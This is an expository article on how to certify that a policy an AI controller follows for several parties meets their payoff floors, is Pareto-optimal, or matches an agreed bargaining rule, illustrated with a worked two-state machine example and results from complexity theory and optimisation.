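# Proving that a chosen AI policy is Pareto-optimal or the agreed bargaining outcome

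## The parties, the policy and the claims to be proved

An AI system may have to serve several parties who want different things from it. For instance, a data centre's scheduler divides computing time among tenants, and an hour given to one is unavailable to the others. The system can follow only one policy (a rule that tells it what to do in each situation), so someone has to choose it. The parties who did not choose it have good reason to want a proof that the choice was sound.

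The parties may want proof of three different claims. A party may want to know that it will receive at least some minimum. It may also want to know that the policy is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy would give one party more without giving another less. And if the parties agreed beforehand on a rule for sharing the gains from cooperation, each will want to know that the policy is the one required by that rule. The vocabulary for these claims comes from game theory, and most of the proof techniques come from optimisation. The demand that an AI system come with a proof is part of a research agenda that a group of computer scientists set out in 2024.

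### Guaranteed-safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines guaranteed-safe AI as a family of approaches that give an AI system a high-assurance, quantitative guarantee about its behaviour. Three components produce the guarantee. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification describes, in the model's terms, which effects are acceptable. A verifier supplies a proof that the system meets the specification in the model, or something weaker, such as an upper bound on the probability of failure. In one of the paper's examples, which concerns DNA synthesis machines, the world model relates molecular structures to disease, the specification requires rejecting sequences that could go into a pathogen, and an AI agent verifies whether each sequence's risk stays below a conservative bound.

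A policy π takes the observations and actions so far and returns a probability for each possible next action, so it may randomise. A world model m takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because the modeller may not know which distribution is right. The specification ψ takes a policy and a world model and returns a number between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permissible range. The result is relative to m, so if the model is badly wrong, even a flawless proof may not apply to the real world.

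Dalrymple and colleagues expect the approach to help parties who do not trust one another, because every party can audit the specification. They compare this with the mutual verification that made several nuclear treaties possible. In their example of a data centre with many tenants, the specification combines legal limits on computing and security against breaches with "efficient allocation according to business agreements". The example does not define "efficient". Checking a legal limit only requires comparing it with what the scheduler does, but whether an allocation is efficient depends on all the allocations the scheduler could have made instead.

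### A controller for two parties

Alternatives are easier to discuss precisely in a world model small enough to calculate with by hand. The usual choice is a Markov decision process (MDP). *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) defines an MDP by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The reward in an ordinary MDP is a single number. The survey covers the variant in which each step yields a list of numbers, one for each objective. Here, the list has one number for each party.

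Suppose parties A and B share a machine, and an AI controller runs it. The machine starts in the state "normal". Each step's reward counts half as much as the previous step's. In each state, the controller chooses between two actions, each with only one possible next state.

| State | Action | Reward (A, B) | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| normal | fast | (6, 0) | worn |
| normal | slow | (1, 4) | normal |
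| worn | repair | (0, 6) | normal |
| worn | run on | (4, 0) | worn |

A deterministic policy fixes one action for each state, so there are four policies. The two that choose "slow" in "normal" never reach "worn", so they behave the same way, which leaves three cases.

If the controller always goes slow, A collects 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, and B collects four times as much, or 8.

If the machine goes fast and then repairs, it alternates between the two states. A receives 6 on every other step, starting with the first, and discounting over two steps makes each reward worth a quarter of the previous one. A's total is 6 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 8. B receives the same rewards one step later, so B's total is half as much, or 4.

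If it goes fast and then runs on, A receives 6 once and 4 on every step after that. This comes to 6 + 4 × (1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 10, and B gets nothing.

A policy's payoff vector lists the expected value it gives each party. The three vectors here are (2, 8), (8, 4) and (10, 0). With one party, the controller could choose the policy with the highest value, but with two it can't, because A prefers (8, 4) to (2, 8) and B prefers the reverse. Roijers and colleagues point out that, in general, value vectors only partly order the policies, and that identifying the best one requires further information about priorities.

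Besides choosing one of these three outcomes, the parties can toss a coin before the first step and commit the controller to the policy it selects. By adjusting the probabilities in such a lottery, they can reach any point on the straight line between two outcomes. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, used this observation to argue that the set of possible payoffs is convex, meaning that it contains the line between any two of its points. For the controller, lotteries over the three outcomes produce every point in the triangle with corners (2, 8), (8, 4) and (10, 0). This triangle is the achievable set, the set of all payoff vectors that some allowed policy produces.

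Suppose the controller randomises as it goes along, tossing a fair coin on each visit to "normal" to choose between fast and slow, and always repairs a worn machine. Let v be the payoff vector of this policy. Slow yields (1, 4) and returns the machine to "normal" one step later, for a total of (1, 4) + v/2. Fast followed by repair yields (6, 3) after discounting and returns it two steps later, for a total of (6, 3) + v/4. The average of the two totals must equal v, so v = (3.5, 3.5) + 3v/8, which gives v = (5.6, 5.6). A single lottery at the start, with a 60 per cent chance of fast-then-repair and a 40 per cent chance of always slow, gives the same vector.

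Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) proved in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* that the achievable set of a finite, discounted MDP is a convex polytope (with two parties, usually a polygon) whose corners all come from deterministic policies. The policies they consider depend only on the current state, and their proof assumes that every state has some chance of being the starting state. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) makes the same assumption about starting states. The controller always starts in "normal", so the result does not strictly cover it. But we can give "worn" a tiny starting probability, apply the result, and let that probability shrink to zero. The payoff vectors barely change, and the limit is the triangle.

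### Floors, dominance and bargains

A floor is the minimum payoff that a party's constraint sets. A policy that violates any floor, however well it does otherwise, is inferior to every policy that meets them all. Roijers and colleagues state this rule for constraints in general.

Suppose that if A and B fail to agree, A uses an old machine of its own, worth 2 to it, and B gets nothing. These payoffs, (2, 0), are the disagreement point. Neither party would accept less, so the controller's floors can be set at 2 for A and 0 for B. A specification for guaranteed-safe AI could express this directly, with ψ equal to 1 when both expected payoffs reach their floors and 0 otherwise.

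Suppose the person selecting the policy proposes an even lottery between always slow and fast-then-run-on, which seems fair because each party gets a 50% chance of its favourite policy. A expects (2 + 10)/2 = 6 and B expects (8 + 0)/2 = 4. The selector can prove that both floors hold. But fast-then-repair gives (8, 4), which is 2 more for A and the same for B.

One payoff vector dominates another if it gives every party at least as much and some party strictly more. For example, (8, 4) dominates (6, 4). A policy is Pareto-optimal if no allowed policy has a payoff vector that dominates its own. In the triangle, the Pareto-optimal vectors lie on the two upper edges, from (2, 8) to (8, 4) and from (8, 4) to (10, 0). The lottery's (6, 4) lies on the bottom edge and is about as far from Pareto-optimal as any vector in the triangle.

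The floors do not prevent this. A's payoff is at least 2 and B's is at least 0 everywhere in the triangle, so any policy the selector might install can be proved to meet the floors. Tighter floors would exclude some bad policies, but they could also exclude good ones. For example, if A's floor were 3, always slow would fail it despite being Pareto-optimal.

Some proof methods establish only a weaker notion of optimality. A policy is weakly Pareto-optimal if no allowed policy makes every party strictly better off. Suppose the parties had ruled out all lotteries except the selector's coin toss. The coin toss, which gives (6, 4), would then be weakly Pareto-optimal, because no other allowed policy is strictly better for both A and B. It would still not be Pareto-optimal, because fast-then-repair gives A 2 more units and B the same payoff. If all lotteries are allowed, the coin toss is not even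 weakly Pareto-optimal, because the 5:1 mixture of fast-then-repair and always slow gives about (7, 4.67), which is better for both.

More than one policy can be Pareto-optimal. Always slow and fast-then-run-on both are, and A and B would care which one was chosen. A bargaining rule picks one payoff vector from the achievable set, given the disagreement point. The best-known rule is Nash's. He laid down conditions that the chosen point should satisfy, including that no other point is strictly better for both bargainers (the weak form of Pareto optimality). He showed that only one point satisfies these conditions, the one with the greatest product of the two parties' gains, where a gain is a party's payoff minus its payoff at the disagreement point. At (8, 4) A gains 6 and B gains 4, for a product of 24, and no other point in the triangle has a product as large.

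Nash assumed that the disagreement point belongs to the set of possible outcomes, but (2, 0) lies outside the triangle because no policy of the controller leaves the pair that badly off. The parties can fix this by counting "no agreement" as one more option. The enlarged set has the same upper edges, so the Pareto-optimal vectors and the Nash outcome stay the same.

### Certificates and dual bounds

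Drawing a triangle settles these questions for a machine with two states. For a realistic system, a large program will have selected the policy, and a party who distrusts the selector has little reason to trust the selector's program. A certificate avoids the need for that trust. It is data supplied with a result that lets a simple program, the checker, confirm the result.

The greatest common divisor makes a good everyday case. Somebody reports that the largest whole number dividing both 84 and 30 is 6. It is easy to confirm that 6 divides both. But how does one know that no larger number does, short of trying them all? McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, describe the certificate, which consists of two further integers. Here they are −1 and 3, because (−1) × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide this combination of them,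 hence must divide 6, and so cannot be larger than 6. The checker does two divisions, two multiplications and an addition. It doesn't need to know how anyone found −1 and 3, or that such integers always exist. (There is a whole theory of algorithms that issue certificates with their answers.)

The divisions confirm that 6 is a common divisor, and the equation proves that no common divisor is larger, so the checker doesn't have to test any other numbers.

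In optimisation, the tool for ruling out better choices is the dual bound, a proven upper limit on what any allowed choice can achieve. McConnell and colleagues illustrate it with matchings. A matching is a set of links in a network, no two of which share a point, and the aim is to find the matching with the most links. Their example has a matching of five links. To show that no matching has six, they label the points so that every link either touches a point labelled 1 or joins two points labelled 2. Four points are labelled 1, so at most four links in a matching can touch them. Three points are labelled 2, so at most one link in a matching can join two of them. Any matching therefore has at most 4 + 1 = 5 links, which means the matching of five is optimal.

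The same reasoning applies to policies. Suppose only A mattered and someone claimed that fast-then-run-on was the best policy for A. A's reward is at most 6 on any step, so no policy can give A more than 6 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 12. This is a valid dual bound, and a checker can confirm it from the reward table. The policy achieves 10, which leaves an optimality gap of 2. We can't tell from the gap alone whether a better policy exists or the bound is too loose. Here the bound is too loose, because going fast wears the machine out and makes a reward of 6 on every step impossible. A better bound would include a penalty for wear, and the multipliers in a dual bound set the size of such penalties. When the bound equals what the policy achieves, the gap is zero and the proof is complete.

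### What the selector may claim

A selector who hands a policy to the parties can make three claims about it: that the floors hold, that the policy is Pareto-optimal, and that it is the agreed rule's choice. The third claim means that the policy's payoff vector is the one the rule picks. Several policies may share that vector, and any of them satisfies the claim. Three of the policies above show that, when the agreed rule is Nash's, some of these claims can be true of a policy while others are false.

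| Policy | Payoffs (A, B) | Floors hold | Pareto-optimal | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even lottery: always slow or fast-then-run-on | (6, 4) | yes | no | 16 |
| Coin toss on each visit to "normal", always repair | (5.6, 5.6) | yes | yes | 20.16 |
| Fast, then repair | (8, 4) | yes | yes | 24 |

In this example, a proof that the policy is Nash's choice would make the other two proofs redundant. The Nash outcome never leaves a party below the disagreement point, where the floors are set. It is also Pareto-optimal, because both parties' gains are positive there and any change that helped one without hurting the other would raise the product of those gains, which is already at its maximum.

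The parties must settle a lot before the claim has a meaning. A can judge whether its own floor holds from the policy, the world model and its own rewards, without knowing what B wants. To judge Pareto optimality, A also needs B's rewards and a list of the policies the parties allow, but no view about who deserves what. For the Nash outcome, the parties must also have accepted the rule and the disagreement point, and the answer can be quite sensitive to the disagreement point. If B turned out to have a fallback worth 4 instead of nothing, the Nash outcome would move from (8, 4) to (5, 6), even though the machine and everyone's rewards were unchanged.

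## Why proving optimality is harder than proving that constraints hold

The selector's three claims differ in how many policies a proof has to cover.

### What each claim ranges over

Party i's expected payoff under policy π is u_i(π), and its floor is f_i. The floor claim, u_i(π) ≥ f_i, involves only π, but a claim that π is Pareto-optimal, or that a bargaining rule selects it, is about every allowed policy π′.

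Besides Nash's rule, two bargaining rules are common. The egalitarian rule maximizes the smallest gain any party makes over the disagreement point. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule divides each party's gain by the largest gain that party could get from any allowed policy that leaves nobody below the disagreement point, then maximizes the smallest of these fractions.

| Claim about π | What must be true | Ranges over | Inputs besides π and the world model |
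|---|---|---|---|
| Floor holds | u_i(π) ≥ f_i | π alone | party i's rewards and floor |
| Weakly Pareto-optimal | under every π′, some party gets no more than under π | all allowed policies | everyone's rewards, the class of allowed policies |
| Pareto-optimal | every π′ gives some party less, or gives all parties the same | all allowed policies | the same |
| Nash | no π′ that leaves everyone at or above the disagreement point has a larger product of gains | all allowed policies | the same, plus the disagreement point |
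| Kalai–Smorodinsky | no π′ has a larger smallest fraction | all allowed policies, and again for each party's largest gain | the same as for Nash |
| Egalitarian | no π′ has a larger smallest gain | all allowed policies | the same as for Nash, plus a common unit for payoffs |

Evaluating a single policy is routine because fixing the policy leaves no choices in the MDP. *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Objectives* (Chatterjee, Majumdar and Henzinger, 2006) notes that the payoffs can then be computed in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. For fast-then-repair, the selector can state payoffs of (8, 4) from "normal" and (4, 8) from "worn". The checker confirms that (6, 0) + (4, 8)/2 = (8, 4) and that (0, 6) + (8, 4)/2 = (4, 8). Only one pair of vectors satisfies both equations, so the stated payoffs are correct and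 the checker can tell whether they meet the floors.

A proof of optimality has to show that no alternative policy is better than the chosen one, and there can be a huge number of alternatives. A machine with 50 states and two actions in each has 2⁵⁰ deterministic policies, over a quadrillion, and infinitely many randomised ones. Nobody can evaluate them one at a time, so a usable proof has to rule them out together.

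### Refuting and confirming

A single policy that Pareto-dominates the chosen one refutes the claim that it is Pareto-optimal, as fast-then-repair does for the even lottery. Confirming the claim requires a compact argument that no such policy exists.

Complexity theory describes this asymmetry with the classes NP and coNP. A yes-or-no question is in NP if every "yes" has a polynomial-length certificate verifiable in polynomial time, and in coNP if every "no" has one. "Is this policy Pareto-optimal?" is in coNP as long as policies are short to write down and quick to evaluate, because a dominating policy certifies the "no".

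The hardest questions in coNP are called coNP-complete, and every other question in coNP translates efficiently into each of them. If the "yes" answers to any one of them always had short certificates, so would the "yes" answers to every question in coNP, and NP and coNP would be the same class. Most complexity theorists think the two classes are different, though nobody has proved it. So when a test for Pareto optimality is coNP-complete, we should expect some optimal choices to have no short proof of optimality. Becker, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) draw this conclusion about elected committees in *Fractional Pareto-Optimality in Multiwinner Voting*. It applies to the worst cases, and many individual policies may still have easy proofs.

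A claim about all policies can have a short proof when the set of achievable payoffs is convex. On the shared machine, the two payoffs add up to 10, 12 and 10 at the three corners of the triangle, so no lottery over the corners can give a total above 12. Fast-then-repair reaches 12, and any policy that dominated it would exceed 12, so it is Pareto-optimal. This is a dual bound with a weight of 1 on each party's payoff. For larger MDPs, Chatterjee and colleagues describe the randomised policies by linear constraints on the discounted frequency with which a policy takes each action in each state. The search for a dominating policy is then a linear program, and if no such policy exists, the dual solution proves it.

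*Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz, 2024) gives certificates for claims that every policy satisfies at least one of several bounds. Weak Pareto optimality of a policy π is such a claim, since it means that every policy gives at least one party no more than π does. The certificates are short lists of numbers that satisfy linear inequalities, and linear programming finds them in polynomial time. They cover the probability of reaching a goal and long-run average rewards, but not discounted rewards. For long-run averages, *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives* (2011) also gives a polynomial-time test of whether a given payoff vector is Pareto-optimal.

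The selector doesn't need to list the whole frontier, which can be very large. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2008) adapts a shortest-path construction to show that, even with two objectives, the number of corners on the frontier can grow faster than any polynomial in the model's size.

### Policies that may not randomise

Chatterjee and colleagues note that some controllers, such as circuits, may have no source of randomness. They prove that whether any policy gives each party at least its target payoff can be decided in polynomial time when policies may randomise. The problem becomes NP-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in NP, when the policy must be deterministic and depend only on the current state. *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs* (2019) extends the hardness result to other kinds of expected reward, again with only two objectives.

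The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the whole numbers on a list add up to a target p. Each number is the value of a job, and the jobs come up one after another. The controller gives each job to A or B. There is no discounting, though rescaling the rewards would allow for it. If the jobs are worth S in total, a deterministic policy yields (s, S − s), where s is the value of A's jobs. The policy gives A at least p and B at least S − p exactly when A's jobs add up to p.

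This theorem is about reaching a target, and a policy that reaches it is a short certificate for a "yes". Chatterjee and colleagues don't state a result about testing optimality, but adding one action to their construction gives one. Suppose the controller can decline all the jobs before the first one, which gives A a payoff of p − ½ and B a payoff of S − p − ½. A deterministic policy dominates declining only if s is between p − ½ and p + ½, and since s is a whole number, it must equal p. Declining is therefore Pareto-optimal among deterministic policies exactly when no set of jobs adds up to p, so testing for Pareto optimality is coNP-complete. Weak Pareto optimality is no easier to test here, because a policy with s = p is strictly better for both parties than declining.

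Suppose the jobs are worth 3, 5 and 8, and p is 9. Declining gives (8.5, 6.5). The jobs A receives can total 0, 3, 5, 8, 11, 13 or 16, but never 9, so declining is Pareto-optimal. We can list every case for three jobs but not for a hundred, and no general shortcut is known. If the controller could randomise, it could give A the job worth 8 with probability 2/3 and the jobs worth 3 and 8 with probability 1/3. That yields (9, 7), which is better for both than declining. The rule against lotteries therefore makes declining optimal, and it also removes the convexity that would have allowed a short proof.

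The same difficulty applies to the bargaining claims. Suppose S is even, the disagreement point is (0, 0), and declining gives each party S/2 − 1/(2S). Then all three bargaining rules select declining exactly when the jobs can't be divided into two sets of equal value.

### Goods that cannot be split

The best-known hardness result of this kind is about dividing indivisible goods, such as whole servers that a scheduler assigns to tenants. In *On the Complexity of Efficiency and Envy-Freeness in Fair Division*, de Keijzer, Bouveret and colleagues (2009) proved that deciding whether a given allocation is Pareto-optimal is coNP-complete, even when each agent's value for a bundle is just the sum of its values for the items.

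A proof in *Three new complexity results for resource allocation problems* (de Keijzer, 2008) translates a logical formula into a set of agents, a set of items and an allocation that is Pareto-optimal exactly when no assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. A short proof that the allocation is optimal would therefore also be a short proof that the formula can't be satisfied, and nobody expects every unsatisfiable formula to have one.

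De Keijzer's construction uses many agents, but testing Pareto optimality is hard even with two. *Efficient Reallocation under Additive and Responsive Preferences* (2016) proves that the test is coNP-complete for two agents who rank the items in the same order, although in this case the hardness depends on the item values being very large numbers. Bu and Tao report in *Fair and Efficient Allocations* (2026) that the test is also coNP-complete with many agents when item values can take only three sizes, and polynomial when they can take only two. *The Temporary Exchange Problem* (2018) proves that testing weak Pareto optimality is also coNP-complete in a model of exchange.

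Allowing goods to be split changes the answer, much as allowing lotteries does for the controller. *Efficient Fair Division with Minimal Sharing* (2019) gives a test of whether any allocation, including those that split goods, dominates a given one. With n agents and m goods, the test takes time proportional to nm(n + m).

A selector who is free to choose the allocation can often avoid the hard cases. Giving every item to the agent who values it most maximises the total value, so the allocation is Pareto-optimal. A checker can confirm item by item that this was done. Chatterjee and colleagues show that in an MDP, a deterministic policy that maximises the sum of the parties' rewards is also Pareto-optimal, even against randomised policies. But the agreed bargaining rule may require a different policy, and then the selector can't switch to one whose optimality is easier to prove.

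Even where short proofs aren't guaranteed, programs can often find proofs of manageable size. In *Certifying Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Maximum Satisfiability*, Jabs, Berg and colleagues (2025) made a solver for yes-or-no decision variables record its reasoning as proofs that an existing checker accepts. Each time the solver finds a solution, it adds a constraint that excludes that solution and any other that is no better on any objective. Once it derives a contradiction, it has found every undominated outcome. Recording the proofs added 14% to 29% to the running time on average, depending on the method. These proofs concern logical constraints, not MDPs, and some could still be enormous.

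### Optimality within a menu

The parties may restrict the selector to a finite menu of policies, perhaps because they have tested only a few. If the payoffs are known exactly, the proof is simple. The certificate lists the policies and their payoffs, and the checker compares the chosen policy with each of the others. For 100 policies and two parties, checking a Pareto claim takes at most 198 payoff comparisons.

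When the selector estimates payoffs by simulation, it has an interval for each payoff. To show that a rival doesn't dominate the chosen policy, the selector only needs to find one party whose interval under the chosen policy lies wholly above its interval under the rival. If the intervals overlap for every party, the comparison is inconclusive. If two policies have identical payoffs, no amount of simulation will separate them, and the parties will have to accept optimality proved only to within a tolerance.

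Proving a bargaining claim can require far more precise payoff estimates than ruling out dominance. Fast-then-repair is worth (8, 4), and a lottery that picks it 95% of the time and always slow 5% of the time is worth (7.7, 4.2). A's payoffs differ by 0.3, so an error margin just below 0.15 on each is enough to show that the lottery doesn't dominate fast-then-repair. For Nash's rule, the selector must tell apart the products of gains, which are 24 and 23.94. If it calculates them from the payoff intervals, the margin must be below about 0.003. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so this takes roughly 2,500 times as many simulations.

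The proof also requires every interval it uses to contain the true value. With 100 policies and two parties, there are 200 intervals, and at 95% confidence each, we should expect about ten to miss. We can have 95% confidence in the whole set if each interval has at most a 0.025% chance of missing.

Even perfect estimates prove only that the policy is the best on the menu. Suppose the menu contains always slow, fast-then-run-on and the even lottery between them, with payoffs (2, 8), (10, 0) and (6, 4). The lottery is Pareto-optimal on this menu. It is also the Nash choice, because its product of gains is 16 and the other two products are zero, and it satisfies the Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian conditions in the table. The selector has made a wasteful policy pass every test by leaving fast-then-repair off the menu.

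For committees of k members, Becker and colleagues construct cases where a mixture of committees would give every voter almost k times as much as a Pareto-optimal committee does. They also describe a funding body that chooses from a coarse shortlist of projects. Its portfolio can be Pareto-optimal for that shortlist but not once the projects are divided into parts, and applicants can exploit this when they decide what to submit.

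### The class of allowed policies belongs in the certificate

A certificate has to specify the allowed policies: which actions they may take, whether they may randomise, whether they may remember earlier states, and the full list of policies if there is one. Otherwise the parties can't tell which alternatives the proof rules out. They should also agree on the set of allowed policies before the selector starts searching, so that the selector can't define the set to favour a particular policy.

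A Pareto-optimal policy stays Pareto-optimal when other policies are removed, so a proof against a large class also covers any smaller class that still contains the policy. The Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome, however, can change when a policy it doesn't use is removed. On the shared machine, the rule picks (6.8, 4.8) and gives no weight to fast-then-run-on. If the parties remove that policy, A's largest possible gain falls from 8 to 6, and the choice moves to about (6, 5.33), which is better for B.

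Whether a proof of optimality must also consider policies with memory depends on how rewards are combined over time. With discounted rewards, Chatterjee and colleagues show that for every policy, including those that use the whole history, some randomised memoryless policy, which depends only on the current state, has the same payoffs. A proof that considers only memoryless policies therefore covers all policies. They also give an example with long-run average rewards where memoryless policies can't match the payoffs of a policy with memory. Every memoryless policy gives the two parties averages that add up to 1. A policy with memory can favour one party until its average is close to 1, then the other, for longer and longer stretches. Their definition counts the highest level that a running average keeps returning to, so both parties get 1. A certificate that covered only memoryless policies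 could therefore label (½, ½) optimal even though (1, 1) was available.

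## Weighted sums, Chebyshev distances and KKT conditions

Comparing total payoffs proved that fast-then-repair is Pareto-optimal, but it can't prove the same of the policy that tosses a coin on each visit to "normal" and always repairs, because that policy's payoffs of (5.6, 5.6) fall short of the highest total. We can prove it with a weighted total instead. If A's payoff counts double and B's counts triple, the coin-toss policy scores 2 × 5.6 + 3 × 5.6 = 28. Always slow, with payoffs of (2, 8), and fast-then-repair, with (8, 4), also score 28, while fast-then-run-on, with (10, 0), scores 20. A lottery's score is the average of the scores of the policies in it, so nothing in the triangle scores more than 28.

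### Positive weights and zero weights

Suppose a policy π maximises the weighted sum w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ over all allowed policies, and every weight is positive. If some π′ dominated π, every term would be at least as large under π′ and at least one would be larger, so the sum would be larger too. This contradicts the choice of π, so π is Pareto-optimal. The proof holds even if the achievable set isn't convex and policies can't randomise.

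If a party's weight is zero, that party's losses don't change the sum. Suppose the machine has an extra action in "normal" that gives B a reward of 4, gives A nothing and leaves the machine normal. Always taking it is worth (0, 8). With a weight of 0 for A and 1 for B, this policy ties with always slow for the highest score, even though always slow dominates it. A policy that maximises such a sum is still weakly Pareto-optimal, because a policy strictly better for everyone would increase every term with a positive weight.

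### Which policies have weights

The converse, that every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum, holds if the set of achievable payoff vectors is convex, though some weights may have to be zero. If π is weakly Pareto-optimal, no achievable payoff vector is strictly better than π's for every party. A straight line (a hyperplane if there are more than two parties) therefore separates the achievable set from the vectors that would be strictly better for everyone. The coefficients of that line are the weights, and none of them is negative. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved the converse for randomised memoryless policies in discounted MDPs. Many researchers had believed that the payoffs of these policies formed a non-convex set, and that weighted sums would therefore miss some of the frontier.

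Zero weights can be unavoidable when the frontier is curved. Suppose A and B could reach any non-negative payoffs (a, b) with a² + b² ≤ 1, which is a quarter of a disc. The point (1, 0) is Pareto-optimal, since B can't gain unless A loses. If B gains 0.1, A loses only about 0.005, a ratio of 20 to 1. For a gain of 0.01 the ratio is 200 to 1, and it grows without limit as the gain shrinks. So if B has any positive weight, some small gain for B outweighs A's loss, and (1, 0) maximises a weighted sum only when B's weight is zero.

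Geoffrion's 1968 article *Proper efficiency and the theory of vector maximization* introduced a definition that excludes such points. A Pareto-optimal policy is properly efficient if there is a number M such that, whenever another policy gives some party more, some other party loses at least 1/M times as much. Every policy that maximises a weighted sum with all weights positive is properly efficient. If the achievable set is convex, every properly efficient policy also maximises such a sum. With two parties, the properly efficient points are those where the frontier's slope is neither zero nor infinite (*Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making*, 2024).

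Isermann (1974), in *Proper Efficiency and the Linear Vector Maximum Problem*, proved that every Pareto-optimal solution to a linear problem is properly efficient. By Geoffrion's theorem, every such solution therefore maximises a weighted sum with all weights positive. The result covers discounted MDPs because payoffs are linear in the frequencies with which a policy takes each action. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reaches the same conclusion through linear-programming duality, if the parties agree on the transition probabilities. If each party has its own world model, some Pareto-optimal outcomes may require policies with memory, and finding the best policy for given weights can be NP-hard.

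Fast-then-repair has the highest weighted sum whenever the ratio of A's weight to B's is between 2/3 and 2. The coin-toss policy reaches the highest sum only at exactly 2/3, where it ties with every other policy on its edge of the triangle. Lu and colleagues point out that this makes weights poorly suited to finding randomised policies. With a tiny error in the weights, the search returns a corner, and even with the exact weights it can return any policy on the edge. A certificate avoids this problem because the checker already has the policy and only needs to confirm that its weighted sum equals the maximum.

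### Policies that no weights select

Forbidding lotteries can destroy the convexity that these converses rely on. Suppose the parties allow only policies that fix one action for each state, and the machine has a "medium" action in "normal" that gives A 2 and B 3 and leaves the machine normal. The policy of always choosing medium has value (4, 6). No other policy dominates it, because always slow gives A less and the other two give B less.

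Yet no weights select always medium. With weights (2, 3) it scores 26, which is less than 28. For other weights, we can use a lottery that picks always slow with probability 2/3 and fast-then-repair with probability 1/3, worth about (4, 6.67). The parties have forbidden this lottery, but we can still calculate its score. If B's weight is positive, the lottery outscores always medium, so at least one of the two policies in it must too. If B's weight is zero, fast-then-run-on has the highest score. *ParetoChat* (2026) uses the standard terms, calling an undominated outcome supported if some weighted sum selects it and unsupported if none does.

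The always-medium policy is undominated only because the allowed policies can't depend on how many steps have passed. A policy that went slow once and then switched to fast-then-repair would be worth (1, 4) + (8, 4)/2 = (5, 6), which is better for A than always medium and the same for B.

Minimizing the weighted Chebyshev distance can select unsupported policies. The distance is measured from a reference point r that is better for each party than any policy, such as (11, 9) here, since A can get at most 10 and B at most 8. It equals the largest weighted shortfall, maxᵢ wᵢ(rᵢ − uᵢ), where rᵢ − uᵢ is party i's shortfall. With weights (1/7, 1/3), the policy with the smallest distance is always medium.

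| Policy | Payoffs (A, B) | A's weighted shortfall | B's weighted shortfall | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always slow | (2, 8) | 1.29 | 0.33 | 1.29 |
| Always medium | (4, 6) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fast, then repair | (8, 4) | 0.43 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Fast, then run on | (10, 0) | 0.14 | 3 | 3 |

The weights come from always medium's own shortfalls, which are 7 and 3. The same method works for any policy π. With wᵢ = 1/(rᵢ − uᵢ(π)), π has a distance of exactly 1, and another policy has a smaller distance only if it gives every party strictly more. So π minimises this distance exactly when it is weakly Pareto-optimal, whether or not the achievable set is convex. *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Hairi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) varies the weights to steer a learning algorithm towards different trade-offs.

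Minimising the plain distance guarantees only weak Pareto optimality. With both weights equal to 1, fast-then-repair has shortfalls of 3 and 5, so its distance is 5. If the parties also allow the even lottery worth (6, 4), its shortfalls are 5 and 5, so it ties with fast-then-repair even though fast-then-repair dominates it. Steuer and Choo's 1983 remedy, which *Augmenting Bi-objective Branch and Bound by Scalarization-Based Information* (2023) uses, adds a small multiple ρ of the total shortfall to the distance. With ρ = 0.01, fast-then-repair scores 5.08 and the lottery 5.10. A policy that dominates another has a smaller total shortfall and no larger maximum, so every minimiser of the augmented distance is Pareto-optimal. But ρ has to be small. In the table's example, always medium has the lowest score only while ρ is below 1/3. Above that, fast-then-repair scores lower because its total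 shortfall is 8 and always medium's is 10.

The recipe for the weights almost restates the definition of weak Pareto optimality, so we shouldn't expect it to make the proof easier. If lotteries are allowed, minimising the distance is a linear program, and the dual solution proves the minimum. If lotteries are forbidden, we can still calculate the minimum with lotteries and use it as a lower bound. In the example this bound is about 0.91, which is too low to prove that the minimum is 1.

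Branch and bound closes the gap by dividing the policies into groups and finding a bound for each. Policies that never go fast give A at most 4, so their distance is at least (11 − 4)/7 = 1. Policies that go fast give B at most 4, so their distance is at least (9 − 4)/3 = 5/3. These two groups cover every allowed policy, so every allowed policy has a distance of at least 1, which completes the proof. The number of groups needed may grow exponentially with the size of the model, as we'd expect given that testing Pareto optimality among deterministic policies is coNP-complete.

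*Deterministic Pareto-Optimal Policy Synthesis for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Joshi, Lauffer and Seshia, 2026) applies the Chebyshev idea to deterministic policies in MDPs. Its algorithm computes value estimates that are upper bounds on the true frontier and improve monotonically. The extracted policies are approximately Pareto-optimal, so a proof based on them would still have to account for the approximation error.

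### Benson's test

A test that Benson introduced in 1978 doesn't require anyone to choose weights or a reference point. It takes the policy π₀ in question and looks for the largest total improvement that harms nobody:

maximise s₁ + … + sₙ, subject to uᵢ(π) = uᵢ(π₀) + sᵢ and sᵢ ≥ 0 for every party i.

The maximum is 0 exactly when π₀ is Pareto-optimal. For the even lottery, worth (6, 4), the test searches the part of the triangle where A gets at least 6 and B at least 4. The highest total there is 12, at (8, 4), so the test returns fast-then-repair with an improvement of 2. That policy must be Pareto-optimal, because any policy that dominated it would have been a bigger improvement on the lottery, so the test returns 0 when applied to it. Changing the units in which the parties measure their payoffs can change the size of an improvement, but not whether it is zero.

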